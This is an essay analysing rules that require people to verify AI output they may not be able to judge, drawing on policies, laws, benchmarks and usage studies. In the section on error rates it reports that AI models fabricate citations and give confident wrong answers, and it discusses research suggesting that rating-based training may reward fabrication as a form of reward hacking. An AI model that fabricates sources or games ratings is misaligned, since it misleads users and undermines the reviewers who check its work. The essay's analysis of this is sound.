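# Rules that require people to check AI output they lack the expertise to judge

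## The instruction to check AI output, and why it may ask too much

Employers, courts, universities, regulators and AI companies often tell people to check an AI system's output before using it or passing it on. A *verification mandate* is any rule, contract term or official instruction that requires this. The rationale is that AI systems make mistakes, and the person who asked for the output sees it first, so that person should look for them. But many people use AI for work they could not do themselves, and they may also be unable to tell whether that work was done well.

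Take a marketing manager at a company that sells televisions, who has planned campaigns for years but has no training in statistics. She needs a sales forecast for the next quarter, and the company's analysts are too busy to help. She uploads 27 weeks of figures on sales, prices, advertising and promotions to an AI system and asks it for a forecast. A few minutes later, it gives her one, with a page explaining how it was made. Company policy requires her to verify AI output before she circulates it. She is conscientious, so she reads the page and tries to check the forecast.

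### What the manager can and cannot see

The manager is imaginary, but her task is close to the ones that Virk and Liu (2025) gave to marketing and sales professionals in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*. The AI writes a program, runs it, and describes its methods and results in ordinary prose. The user sees only the prose, not the program. In one example, the AI compared two techniques for predicting sales. Linear regression assumes that sales rise or fall in a straight line with factors such as price and advertising. A random forest combines many decision trees and can follow more complicated patterns. The AI fitted both to 80% of the data, tested them on the other 20%, and chose the random forest because it had the lower mean squared error, about 133,936,095.

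The manager can do very little with that number. Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual sales, so it comes in squared units, which are hard to interpret. A person with some statistics would take the square root, get roughly 11,600, and compare that with sales in a normal week. An error of 11,600 is small for a company with weekly sales of a million but very large for one with weekly sales of 20,000. The manager does not know to do this. She reads that the random forest beat the alternative, which is true, but both models could still be bad. She is also unlikely to work out that 20% of 27 weeks is five or six weeks, which is little data for choosing a model.

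Other faults are closer to what the manager knows. When Virk and Liu asked the AI how much the best price between $800 and $1,200 would increase sales, it tested only $1,000. It explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. When it searched for the mix of conditions that would maximise sales, it adjusted competitors' online advertising, which the company doesn't control. Noticing these faults doesn't require statistics, and the manager knows more about holidays and competitors than most statisticians do. Whether people in her position notice such faults is an empirical question, and Virk and Liu's participants often missed them.

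The program itself can also be wrong. Virk and Liu show a snippet in which the AI called a function that does not exist. An invented function tends to halt the program, so the AI can find and fix the error. But if a calculation runs smoothly on the wrong column of the spreadsheet, the prose summary may read exactly as it would have if the column had been right.

### Measuring her check

A *non-expert* is a person who could not reliably do a task, or judge whether it has been done, without help. The term is relative to the task and does not imply anything about intelligence or seniority. The manager, for example, is a non-expert on the forecasting model but an expert on the campaign calendar that goes into it.

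Suppose she reviews twenty forecasts in a year, and four are wrong. Her *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that she marks as wrong, so if she catches one of the four, it is 25%. Her *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that she marks as wrong, so if she also rejects two of the sixteen correct forecasts, it is 12.5%. A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a manager who rejected every forecast would catch 100% of the errors but also reject every correct forecast. She cannot calculate either rate herself, because she would need to know which four forecasts were wrong.

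*Over-reliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, as the manager did three times that year. Psychologists call this *automation bias* when it comes from a general readiness to trust machines. The manager showed automation bias if she accepted the three forecasts because a computer had produced them, and a reminder to be careful would help with that. If she read each one closely and still could not see the fault, the result for the company is the same, but the reminder would not help.

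### How often AI is wrong in late 2026

AI errors are much rarer than they were three years ago. In 2023 two researchers asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews, tried to find every work it cited, and found that 55% of the citations were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely fabricate citations, though some still do. Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models in this way. By September 2026, 44% had expired, meaning that a fifth of the original effect or less remained, and another 34% had weakened. Arguments about verification that rely on error rates from 2023 therefore describe models that few people now use. But the weakened findings include invented names of software packages and false statements on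 niche subjects, so these errors still occur.

Results are worse on harder tests. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five models first released this year fabricated the reference in 35.3% of their responses and got every bibliographic detail right in 31.8%. The contrast with Queen and Zou's result is less surprising given the spread across all 26 models, whose fabrication rates ran from 10.2% to 98.4%. The model with the lowest rate, Claude Opus 4.8, answered only about half the time. The rate depends so heavily on the model, the task and how often the model declines to answer that a single figure for "AI" is not very informative.

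General factual recall shows the same dependence. Artificial Analysis' benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers business, law, health, software and other fields. The most accurate model on it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which credits right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, is 67, which implies that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. So of every 21 questions that it fails to answer correctly, it gives a false answer to about 12 and a partial answer or none to the rest. Artificial Analysis deliberately made the questions difficult by removing those that models had mastered, so the manager's everyday queries will mostly get more accurate answers. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right, so the 4% rate for a version of Gemini 4 does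 not mean that 4% of its answers are wrong.

Ordinary questions produce milder faults. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots repeatedly presented outdated figures as current and rules from one part of the UK as applying to all of it. A reader who does not know that the rules differ between England and Scotland has no reason to suspect the second kind of error.

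Wrong answers also read as well as right ones. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out to test one possible reason. Developers train models partly on ratings of their answers, and an answer that looks well sourced earns a better rating. A fake citation looks as good as a real one to a rater who does not look it up, so the training may reward fabrication. The computer scientist Dan Klein calls these systems "plausibility engines", as quoted in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026). An experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that users trust a chatbot more readily the more conversational it is, even when it is badly wrong, according to McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026).

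Good figures on how many people use AI for work like the manager's are harder to find. In Virk and Liu's sample, 18 of 26 marketing and sales professionals said they used tools like ChatGPT to analyse data daily or weekly. Virk and Liu recruited them online and chose people who already worked with marketing data, so the proportion is weak evidence about office workers in general, but it does suggest that the manager's case is not rare.

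Better models may make the problem fade, but Stein argues the opposite in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay whose byline also credits ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM. On Stein's account, people who see a system succeed repeatedly stop scrutinising it and miss the few remaining errors. If nineteen of the manager's twenty forecasts were sound instead of sixteen, she would have fewer errors to find and less reason to look for them.

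### The argument against the mandate

Critics of verification mandates can put their case in five premises, the last of them a judgement about what a rule is for.

1. *The rule makes the user the checker.* The manager asked for the forecast, so the manager has to verify it, and nothing in the policy sends it on to an analyst. A defender of mandates would answer that many rules name a qualified reviewer or leave the user free to find one, and that her company has merely written a poor rule.

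2. *Users turn to AI where their knowledge is thin.* She writes her own campaign briefs and goes to the AI for the statistics, because the statistics are the part she cannot do. Someone who doubts this would say that people mostly use AI to speed up work they already know, and that they make perfectly competent checkers of it.

3. *Finding the errors takes the knowledge they lack.* Stein describes two gaps: a user may not know what a good answer looks like, and may not realise that anything has gone wrong. For data analysis in particular, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) concluded from watching analysts at work that knowledge and experience of the field are often indispensable for grasping what an AI has done. The reply is that checking is frequently easier than doing, since anyone can look up a source, run a test or compare a forecast with last year's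 sales.

4. *So the check misses the errors that matter.* The manager corrects a misspelt product name and approves a model that is off by half. An opponent would say that an attentive reader who knows the business catches a fair number of the serious errors, and that catching some is better than catching none.

5. *A rule whose check fails should be changed.* If the policy yields signatures and few corrections, the people who receive the forecast trust it more than they should. Against this, one can hold that the rule earns its place in other ways, by making a named person answerable and by discouraging careless use.

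The factual premises can be true of one person but not of a colleague. If an analyst in the manager's company asks the same AI for the same forecast, the second premise is false of her, so the argument does not apply to her, although the policy covers both women. The seriousness of the problem for a mandate therefore depends partly on how many of the people it covers are in the manager's position.

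The step from the third premise to the fourth is also weak, because errors can get through for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 citations to works that do not exist. Preprint moderators and journals stopped only a fraction of such errors. Looking up a title takes no special expertise, and the people who wrote and handled those papers presumably had plenty, but they did not check every reference. Axios notes that double-checking can use up the hours that AI saved, and cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who skipped validation mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. More time or a stricter boss might help people catch errors like these, but the manager would still not know to take a square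 root.

The word "changed" in the fifth premise could also mean several things. The company could drop the policy, limit AI to tasks that its users can judge, give the manager better tools for checking, or have somebody else do the check. It could also accept every factual step of the argument and keep the existing policy, adding only a requirement that an analyst sign any forecast that would change a budget.

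## What the rules demand and whom they make the checker

Verification mandates vary a good deal in their wording, which determines whether the user is the checker. The argument against these mandates assumes that the user is. Many mandates apply to everyone alike, regardless of expertise. Several health and safety laws require a reviewer with particular qualifications, and some official guidance warns people against using AI for anything they could not check themselves. One academic conference now requires authors to show that they understand what they submit.

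### AI companies' terms and notices

One of the plainest mandates is in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern personal use of ChatGPT outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Users "must evaluate Output for accuracy" and for fitness for their purpose before they use or share it. They need no qualifications to do this, and they can open an account at 13, with a parent's permission until they are 18. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* gives teenagers much the same job as adults, which is to double-check claims and read any linked sources to see whether they support the answer.

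The clause adds that the evaluation should include "human review as appropriate". A user who reads an answer is already reviewing it, so the phrase presumably means somebody else should sometimes review it too. But the terms do not specify when, or what the second person should know. If the marketing manager had used her own ChatGPT account, she could have complied by asking an analyst for help or by rereading the page.

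Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set a minimum age of 18 and state the duty a little more softly. Users "should not rely on" outputs "without independently confirming their accuracy". The duty also covers actions that the company's AI, Claude, takes on a user's behalf, such as operating software or processing data. In the same passage, Anthropic warns that wrong outputs may look accurate because they are detailed or specific. The nine-digit error figure that came with the manager's forecast is an example of such specific detail.

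In its *Terms of Service* (2026), by contrast, Google tells users not to rely on its services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice, unless the terms of a particular service allow it. The restriction covers these subjects no matter who is asking, so it applies to a cardiologist as much as to her patient. Google repeats the restriction in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, a help page for its chatbot, and asks users to double-check what Gemini writes about people.

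The on-screen notices are shorter and broader. BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes the one beneath Gemini's conversations: "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* gives ChatGPT's version as "Check important info". Users must then decide what is important, which can itself take some knowledge of the subject. The manager would probably consider the sales total important, but she might not think the same of the number of weeks that the AI held back for testing.

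Both OpenAI and Anthropic also explain how to check. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* advises users to compare important information with reliable sources, and always to verify quotations, data, technical information and references. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* asks them to scrutinise high-stakes advice and to open the web pages that Claude cites. This is sensible advice for questions that have published answers, but it is less useful for the forecast, because there are no published figures for next quarter's sales to check it against.

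When a company or a public body buys the AI, the duty to check its output falls first on the organisation. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating output, and the customer can give that job to any employee. Terms that Anthropic uses for US government customers also require the customer to notify its users that they should not rely on factual claims without checking them independently. An official with no say in the contract can therefore have the same duty as someone who signed up at home.

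OpenAI limits users' discretion in the most serious uses. Its terms forbid people to use output about a person for decisions that could legally or materially affect that person, such as those on credit, housing or employment. Its 2025 *Usage policies* prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas "without human review". According to FindLaw, an October 2025 update went further for legal matters and called for a licensed attorney or another legal expert to check the output, so that a user who follows the policy is no longer the only checker.

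None of these terms provides for testing whether users can find errors or whether they look for them. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a short commentary on Gemini's notice as an example of interface design, recommends that designers test such measures on a system's actual users, because attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire. To run such a test, a company could show a sample of users some answers with known mistakes and count how many mistakes they reported.

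### Employees, students and people in court

Employers' policies can be just as general. The City of Boston, in its *Interim Guidelines for Using Generative AI* (2023), tells staff to fact-check and review everything AI generates, and makes it "your responsibility to verify" its claims through independent research. Harvard University's initial guidelines on generative AI, from the same year, make members of the university responsible for any AI-generated material they publish and advise them to review it first. A statistics professor and a first-year student still learning the subject have the same duty under that rule. Neither document sets a standard of expertise for the checker or provides a way to find out whether the check worked.

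Lawyers are in a better position to check AI output. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), an advisory opinion on generative AI, also makes the user the checker, but the user is a licensed professional. It calls for "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", which depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large batch of contracts may not have to read them all if she has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. This comparison tests the tool's accuracy but not the lawyer's ability to judge its output.

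A licensed lawyer is not an expert in every branch of law, and a tax lawyer may know very little about asylum claims. But the profession's general duty of competence already requires a lawyer who takes on an unfamiliar matter to study it or work with a colleague who knows the field. Lawyers who use AI therefore have to check its output themselves, as the manager does, but this is less of a problem for them.

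The duty can still be burdensome. Austin, in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, summarises an argument by Joshua Yuvaraj, who writes about AI in legal practice, that the net value of AI equals its efficiency gains minus the costs of verification. Yuvaraj argues that serious legal work is limited by the time, skill and ethical attention that verification takes, not by how fast AI can write. His formula concerns people who can do the verification. Someone without legal training would also have to pay a lawyer, and avoiding that expense is often why they turned to a chatbot.

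Courts nevertheless put a similar duty on people who represent themselves. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, to first make a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. In 2023 the federal trial court for the Eastern District of Texas added local rules warning litigants without lawyers that AI may produce inaccurate content and requiring them to "review and verify" whatever it generates. The court's rule for lawyers is almost identical. Judges applying Rule 11 can make some allowance for a litigant's lack of training, but the litigant still has to do the checking.

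The judiciary of England and Wales acknowledges this difficulty more openly. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) says that litigants without lawyers "rarely have the skills" to independently verify a chatbot's legal information, and that a chatbot may be the only help some of them get. The guidance nonetheless advises judges who suspect that a litigant has used a chatbot to ask what checks the litigant made, and to remind the litigant that they are responsible for what they submit to the court. The judiciary may have little choice, since a court that excused litigants from this responsibility would have to verify every citation itself.

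Opposing lawyers and judges check some of the AI output that reaches court by looking up the cases cited in a filing, and judges have sanctioned lawyers who cited invented ones. This catches errors that the user's own check missed. It works best on cases that do not exist and less well on real cases that the AI has subtly misstated, particularly if neither side has a lawyer.

### Health rules that require a competent reviewer

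*Competence-matched review* is review by someone whom the rule requires to have expertise in the task. Translation shows why a legislator might want it. A hospital clerk who speaks only English can use AI to translate a consent form into Vietnamese, but she cannot read the result. She will not notice if the translation leaves out a "not" in a sentence about the risks of surgery, however carefully she looks at it.

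A US health regulation, 45 CFR 92.201, requires "a qualified human translator" to review certain machine translations. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the current version in 2024 for health programmes that receive federal funding. Review is required if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to services, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex or technical language. The department defines a qualified translator as someone with demonstrated proficiency in both written languages who can translate accurately and impartially, including any specialised vocabulary. The regulation therefore sets qualifications for the reviewer, but it does not require the programme to find out how many errors the reviewer catches.

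California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, does something similar for health insurance. Insurers may use AI when they review requests for treatment, but the AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may decide that. Because the competence must be specific, a dermatologist would not obviously qualify to refuse a request for heart surgery. The law also requires insurers to review the AI tool's performance periodically. It does not require a similar review of the doctor's decisions, so a doctor might approve every refusal the AI suggests.

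The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to regulate some software that advises clinicians partly by whether they can check its advice. Such software can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device if it meets certain conditions. One is that it is meant to let a health professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. A program that recommends a drug and shows the guideline and patient data behind its choice might qualify, but one that gives only an unexplained risk score would be unlikely to.

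In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this software. It kept the condition about independent review, but it now intends not to enforce the device requirements against programs that offer one recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the programs meet the other conditions. The checker in all these cases is a health professional, so the user and the expert are supposed to be the same person. But the legal condition is that the software be intended to make independent review possible, and a clinician who has the basis of a recommendation in front of her may still lack the time or specialist knowledge to judge it.

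### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most ambitious competence requirement. It divides the duties between the *provider* that develops an AI system and the *deployer* that uses it. Its strictest rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that these include systems for critical uses in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine.

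The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which few rules name. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose suitable people. According to Agent Liability EU, a website on compliance with the AI Act, they need competence, training, authority and support.

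The law is less clear about what the overseer must be competent in. A bank could train a loan officer to operate its credit-scoring system, read its scores and recognise its known faults, but she might still be unable to tell that it had misjudged a farmer's seasonal income. Article 14's requirement that overseers interpret the output "correctly" suggests that they need some knowledge of lending too. However, the article requires all these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a deployer can argue that its overseers need less.

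For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera against a database, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these areas could do a person great harm. The recital that explains the rule, as published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, adds that it could be enough for the system to record the two verifications automatically in its logs. Those logs would show that two people had pressed "confirm", but not whether the second had looked at the face or simply agreed with the first.

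None of these oversight duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments in full. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their designs change significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

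The amendments also narrow Article 14's coverage. The Commission can limit how far the article applies to products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. AI in machinery moves to a list of products to which most of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26, does not directly apply. Machinery has its own safety law, so this need not make anyone less safe, but the Act's definition of a suitable overseer will apply in fewer workplaces than first planned.

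A third change relaxes the training duty. The Act originally obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Under the new text, they must take measures to support its development but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explains in its recitals that a strict obligation would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller ones in particular.

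This softer duty is the only one of the three that would cover the marketing manager if she worked in the EU. A sales forecast is not on the high-risk list, so her company would not have to find a competent overseer, but it would have to do something to support her AI literacy. A short course on how chatbots go wrong might satisfy that duty. She would learn that forecasts can be unreliable but still be unable to tell whether hers was.

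It is also unclear whether anyone will test the overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes methods ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure how effective the oversight is. With a checklist, a regulator could confirm that the bank had trained its loan officers and given them the authority to overrule the system. The regulator would need cases with known answers to learn how many bad recommendations the officers stop. The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on both articles, which could settle how much of this deployers have to do.

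### Guidance against using AI for what you cannot check

A simpler solution is to tell people not to use AI for work they cannot judge. The English and Welsh guidance does this when it turns from litigants to judges. It describes AI tools as a poor way to research new information that a judge cannot verify independently, but says they may be useful for reminding her of material she would recognise as correct. For example, a judge with twenty years' experience of contract disputes could ask a chatbot to remind her of a leading case, but she should not use it to learn patent law.

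The Canadian government's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* similarly advises federal employees to consider, before they start, whether they could identify inaccurate content, and not to use the tool if they cannot confirm the quality of its output. Under Boston's staff policy, an employee with a statistical question beyond her expertise may use AI but must then verify the answer, whereas the Canadian guide, also a staff policy, advises her not to use AI if she could not verify the answer.

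The best-known version is a flowchart by the lawyer Aleksandr Tiulkanov, which Sabzalieva and Valentini (2023) reprinted in UNESCO's *ChatGPT and Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*. Its first question is whether it matters if the output is true. If it does not, as with a limerick for a colleague's birthday, ChatGPT is safe to use. If it does, ChatGPT is safe only if the user has the expertise to verify the output and is able and willing to take full responsibility for any missed inaccuracies.

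The manager's forecast fails at the second question. It matters whether the forecast is right, and she cannot verify it, so she should wait for an analyst. Waiting avoids the contradiction in her company's policy, but it denies her the help she wanted most. If the analysts never have time, she may otherwise have to guess from last year's figures, and an unverified AI forecast could well be better than that.

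These rules also rely on people to recognize the limits of their own expertise. Nobody tests the expertise of the judge, the civil servant or the ChatGPT user before they begin. The manager, who has read sales reports for years, might honestly say she has the expertise to verify a forecast when she can verify only part of it. The flowchart has one box for "expertise", but many real tasks need several kinds.

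### Authors who must explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone furthest towards testing the people who sign AI-assisted work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each 2027 submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so colleagues can also judge the explanation.

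The author is still a checker under this rule, but she has to give some evidence that she could do the job. A person who had pasted an AI's proof into a template would probably struggle to explain why the central step works. The evidence is still indirect, because an author can understand the idea of a proof and miss a mistake on page 30, and a fluent speaker can rehearse an explanation that AI wrote for her. The committee also had an unusual advantage, because its reviewers are experts who can recognise a bad explanation. If the manager recorded a video explaining her forecast to the sales director, he might find even a bad explanation convincing.

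### How far the first premise holds

The most general rules make users responsible for checking AI output whether or not they have the expertise to judge it. These include the AI companies' consumer terms, on-screen notices, Boston's and Harvard's guidelines, and the Texas court's rule for litigants. Rules for lawyers and clinicians do the same, but this is less troubling because these users usually have relevant training. The translation regulation and California's insurance law instead leave the decision to a qualified person, as will the EU's rules for high-risk systems, at least in part, once Article 26 applies.

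Users may consult an expert, as defenders of the general rules point out. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms don't forbid it, and OpenAI's encourage it by mentioning human review. But the manager's analysts were busy, and a litigant who could easily consult a lawyer would be less likely to represent herself.

The rules with competence requirements mostly protect someone other than the user, such as a patient, a job applicant or a person matched by facial recognition. This makes some sense, because people may take risks with their own affairs that they should not take with other people's. But the general rules also cover plenty of work that affects others. If the manager's forecast is twice as high as it should be, the warehouse will order televisions that nobody buys, which affects workers who never agreed to rely on a chatbot.

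The critics should therefore narrow their first premise to the claim that many rules make the user responsible for a check without ensuring that anyone able to do it is involved. None of the rules described here requires an organisation to measure what share of errors its checkers catch, not even those that require the checkers to be experts. How much harm the general rules do depends on who is using AI and for what, because it is reasonable to make a user who knows the subject well responsible for checking the output.

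## Do people use AI where they know least?

The critics' second premise is that people use AI for subjects they know little about. The marketing manager does this when she asks for a sales forecast, which is outside her training. Two other uses are easily confused with this one but don't fully support the premise. If she asked how to relaunch a television that had sold badly, she would be using AI for a harder part of her own work, and though she may be unsure about the relaunch, she would recognise a silly plan. If she asked for a draft email to a retailer, she would be using it for routine work that she could do herself, and she could check the email in a minute.

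OpenAI and Anthropic supply most of the evidence on how common each use is, because they have the records of users' conversations. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI lets them do more than they could before, but their data is still much better than anyone else's.

### Work that belongs to other jobs

The closest thing to a test of this premise is *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Chin and Richmond (2026). They sampled more than 800,000 work-related messages from American ChatGPT users who had stated their occupations. An AI model matched each message to an activity in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks in each occupation, and Chin and Richmond compared that activity with the sender's job. They classed 61.5% of the messages as generic work that many jobs share, such as writing emails, 21.8% as work from the sender's own occupation, and 16.8% as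 work that traditionally belongs to another occupation.

Excluding the generic messages, 43.5% crossed into another occupation. The share was highest among customer service staff, at 77%, and was 53% among marketers. Calculating financial data was one of the three most common finance tasks in every group outside finance.

But people can still know enough to judge work outside their occupation. Discussing products with customers was among the tasks that often crossed occupations, and it made up 70.8% of the customer service work that marketers brought to ChatGPT. A marketer can presumably judge a description of her own company's products. The measure also misses people who lack expertise within their own occupation, such as a tax lawyer who asks about asylum claims. Chin and Richmond acknowledge that they could not see whether users could have done the task without AI, or whether a specialist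 reviewed the result.

Their comparison of large and small workplaces is more worrying for verification mandates. Among people who sent a typical number of messages, 18.9% of messages crossed occupations in workspaces with two to five ChatGPT accounts, compared with 16.3% in those with more than a hundred. One possible reason is that small firms have no specialist to ask, which would mean that the people who most need a second reader are the least likely to have one. The gap is small, though, and does not appear consistently among the heaviest users.

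Work outside one's expertise looks much more common in surveys. In OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), 75% of users said they could now complete tasks they previously could not. The survey covered 9,000 workers at almost 100 businesses, according to DIGIT, a technology news site, and the new tasks included programming and automating spreadsheets. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 82% said AI had widened the scope of their work. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks account for only 4% of Claude sessions, which suggests that managers use Claude largely for other tasks.

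These figures count people, whereas Chin and Richmond counted messages. A designer who asks about a contract once a month and about fonts every day has taken on a new task, but it would account for very few of the designer's messages. The respondents were also keener on AI than most workers, since Anthropic left out infrequent users.

### What users could have done alone

In January 2026 Anthropic published an analysis that addresses users' abilities more directly. It had Claude judge whether users could have completed their tasks without Claude, based on about a million conversations from personal accounts in November 2025. Claude judged that they could have in 88% of the conversations. The figure was 82% for software development and 96% for managing everyday life.

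This is the best single figure against the premise, but it is shaky because Claude had to infer people's abilities from what they typed. Anthropic compared the new ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and says they point in the right direction but are not exact. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026) gives some idea of how hard this is. Seven AI models estimated people's knowledge of various subjects from years of workplace chat, and 27 of those people then rated themselves. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' estimates differed from the self-ratings by 21 to 33 points on average. Claude had a simpler question to answer, but usually much less text to work from.

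Whether someone could do a task alone is also a different question from whether she can check the output now. Someone who could produce a forecast after a month with a statistics textbook could, in a sense, do it alone, but she could not judge one today.

A small share of conversations could still contain a larger share of the errors. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 78% of the conversations about everyday life but only 61% of those about software, where users were less likely to have been able to do the task alone. If Claude failed twice as often on tasks beyond the user, for example, the 12% of conversations about such tasks would produce 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.88), or about 21%, of all failures. About four in five failures would still occur in conversations with users who could have done the work themselves.

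Some evidence also suggests that people use AI for the harder parts of their jobs. Anthropic (2026) found that the tasks people bring to Claude tend to require more education than tasks in the wider economy. The pattern varies by occupation. Travel agents' tasks in Claude's logs include complicated trip planning but not taking payments, while property managers' tasks include bookkeeping but not contract negotiations. However, these comparisons don't account for the user's expertise, and a task that requires a degree may be easy for someone who has one.

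### Knowing the task without knowing the tool

In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic tries to separate users' knowledge of a task from their jobs. The paper covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs software on the user's instructions. Claude rated each user's expertise based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but counts as an expert because she knows exactly which rules a program for reconciling accounts must enforce and notices the case it gets wrong.

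Success depended much more on this expertise than on occupation. By the strictest measure, people in software jobs succeeded in about 30% of sessions and everyone else in about 26%. Users Claude rated as novices at the task succeeded in 15% of sessions, and those it rated intermediate or higher succeeded in 28% to 33%. These comparisons adjust for the kind and value of the work, among other things.

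The accountant's case is a serious problem for the second premise, because studies based on job titles would count her program as the work of someone in another job. The ratings partly reflect how well people check, so they are not independent evidence that knowledge improves checking. Success can also be judged partly by the user's confirmation that she got what she wanted, so if the marketing manager thanked Claude for a bad forecast, her thanks would count as evidence of success.

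### Health, law, tax and coursework

The premise that people use AI where they know least is more plausible outside work, because most people have no medical or legal training. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, and outside work they use it mainly to ask for information or clarification, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Someone who asks for a fact usually doesn't know it, although a nurse who has forgotten a dose may recognise the right one when she sees it.

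*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports how much chatbot use concerned such subjects in two large sets of conversation logs, one from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and the other called WildChat. Among the least active users, health and medicine made up 6.5% of use on Bing Copilot and 4.7% in WildChat. The combined category of law and politics made up about 3.5% in each. Among the most active Bing Copilot users, the share for health was slightly higher, at 8%.

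These percentages don't separate patients from doctors, but the timing of the questions gives a hint about who is asking. Anthropic's survey report also found that medical questions and requests for investment advice make up a larger share of conversations at weekends, when business correspondence falls. If professionals sent most of them, we would expect that share to fall at weekends, though many nurses work on Saturdays. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. That is weaker evidence about ordinary taxpayers, because accountants are also busiest then. Stronger evidence is that 27% of the survey's respondents said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have to buy. Some of those services probably included advice from a person qualified to check the answer.

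Students who use AI for coursework are usually asking about things they do not yet know, since they take a course to learn them. Coursework made up 19% of the conversations in Anthropic's January analysis. A student may still know enough to check a particular answer, especially late in the course, and a teacher who marks the work provides a second check that the manager does not have.

### People who choose work they can check

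Defenders of mandates can reply that users choose sensibly what to delegate. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many said they preferred to give Claude tasks whose results they could easily verify. One praised Claude for work where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work.

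The same people also used Claude outside their specialties. One engineer who normally worked on the parts of software that users don't see built a complex user interface and surprised the company's designers. Another admitted to knowing little about Git and Linux, two standard programming tools, and relied on Claude to make up for it. The engineers disagreed about whether this was wise. Some used Claude only for work they knew well, so that they could follow everything it did. A security engineer described a clever but dangerous proposal from Claude that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem.

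An interface suits this kind of work because its maker can click the buttons and see what happens, but it may still have security holes that clicking doesn't reveal. Anthropic's staff are also an unusual group. They work for the company that makes the tool, they did not answer anonymously, and an engineer working outside her specialty still knows much more about software than the marketing manager does.

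Students also adapt their checks to the task. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (Nizamani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed 211 undergraduates through seven assignments. The students reported more testing on structured tasks and more web searching on open-ended ones, and most used several methods. But their course taught them to verify AI output, and the study relied on their own reports without measuring whether the checks worked.

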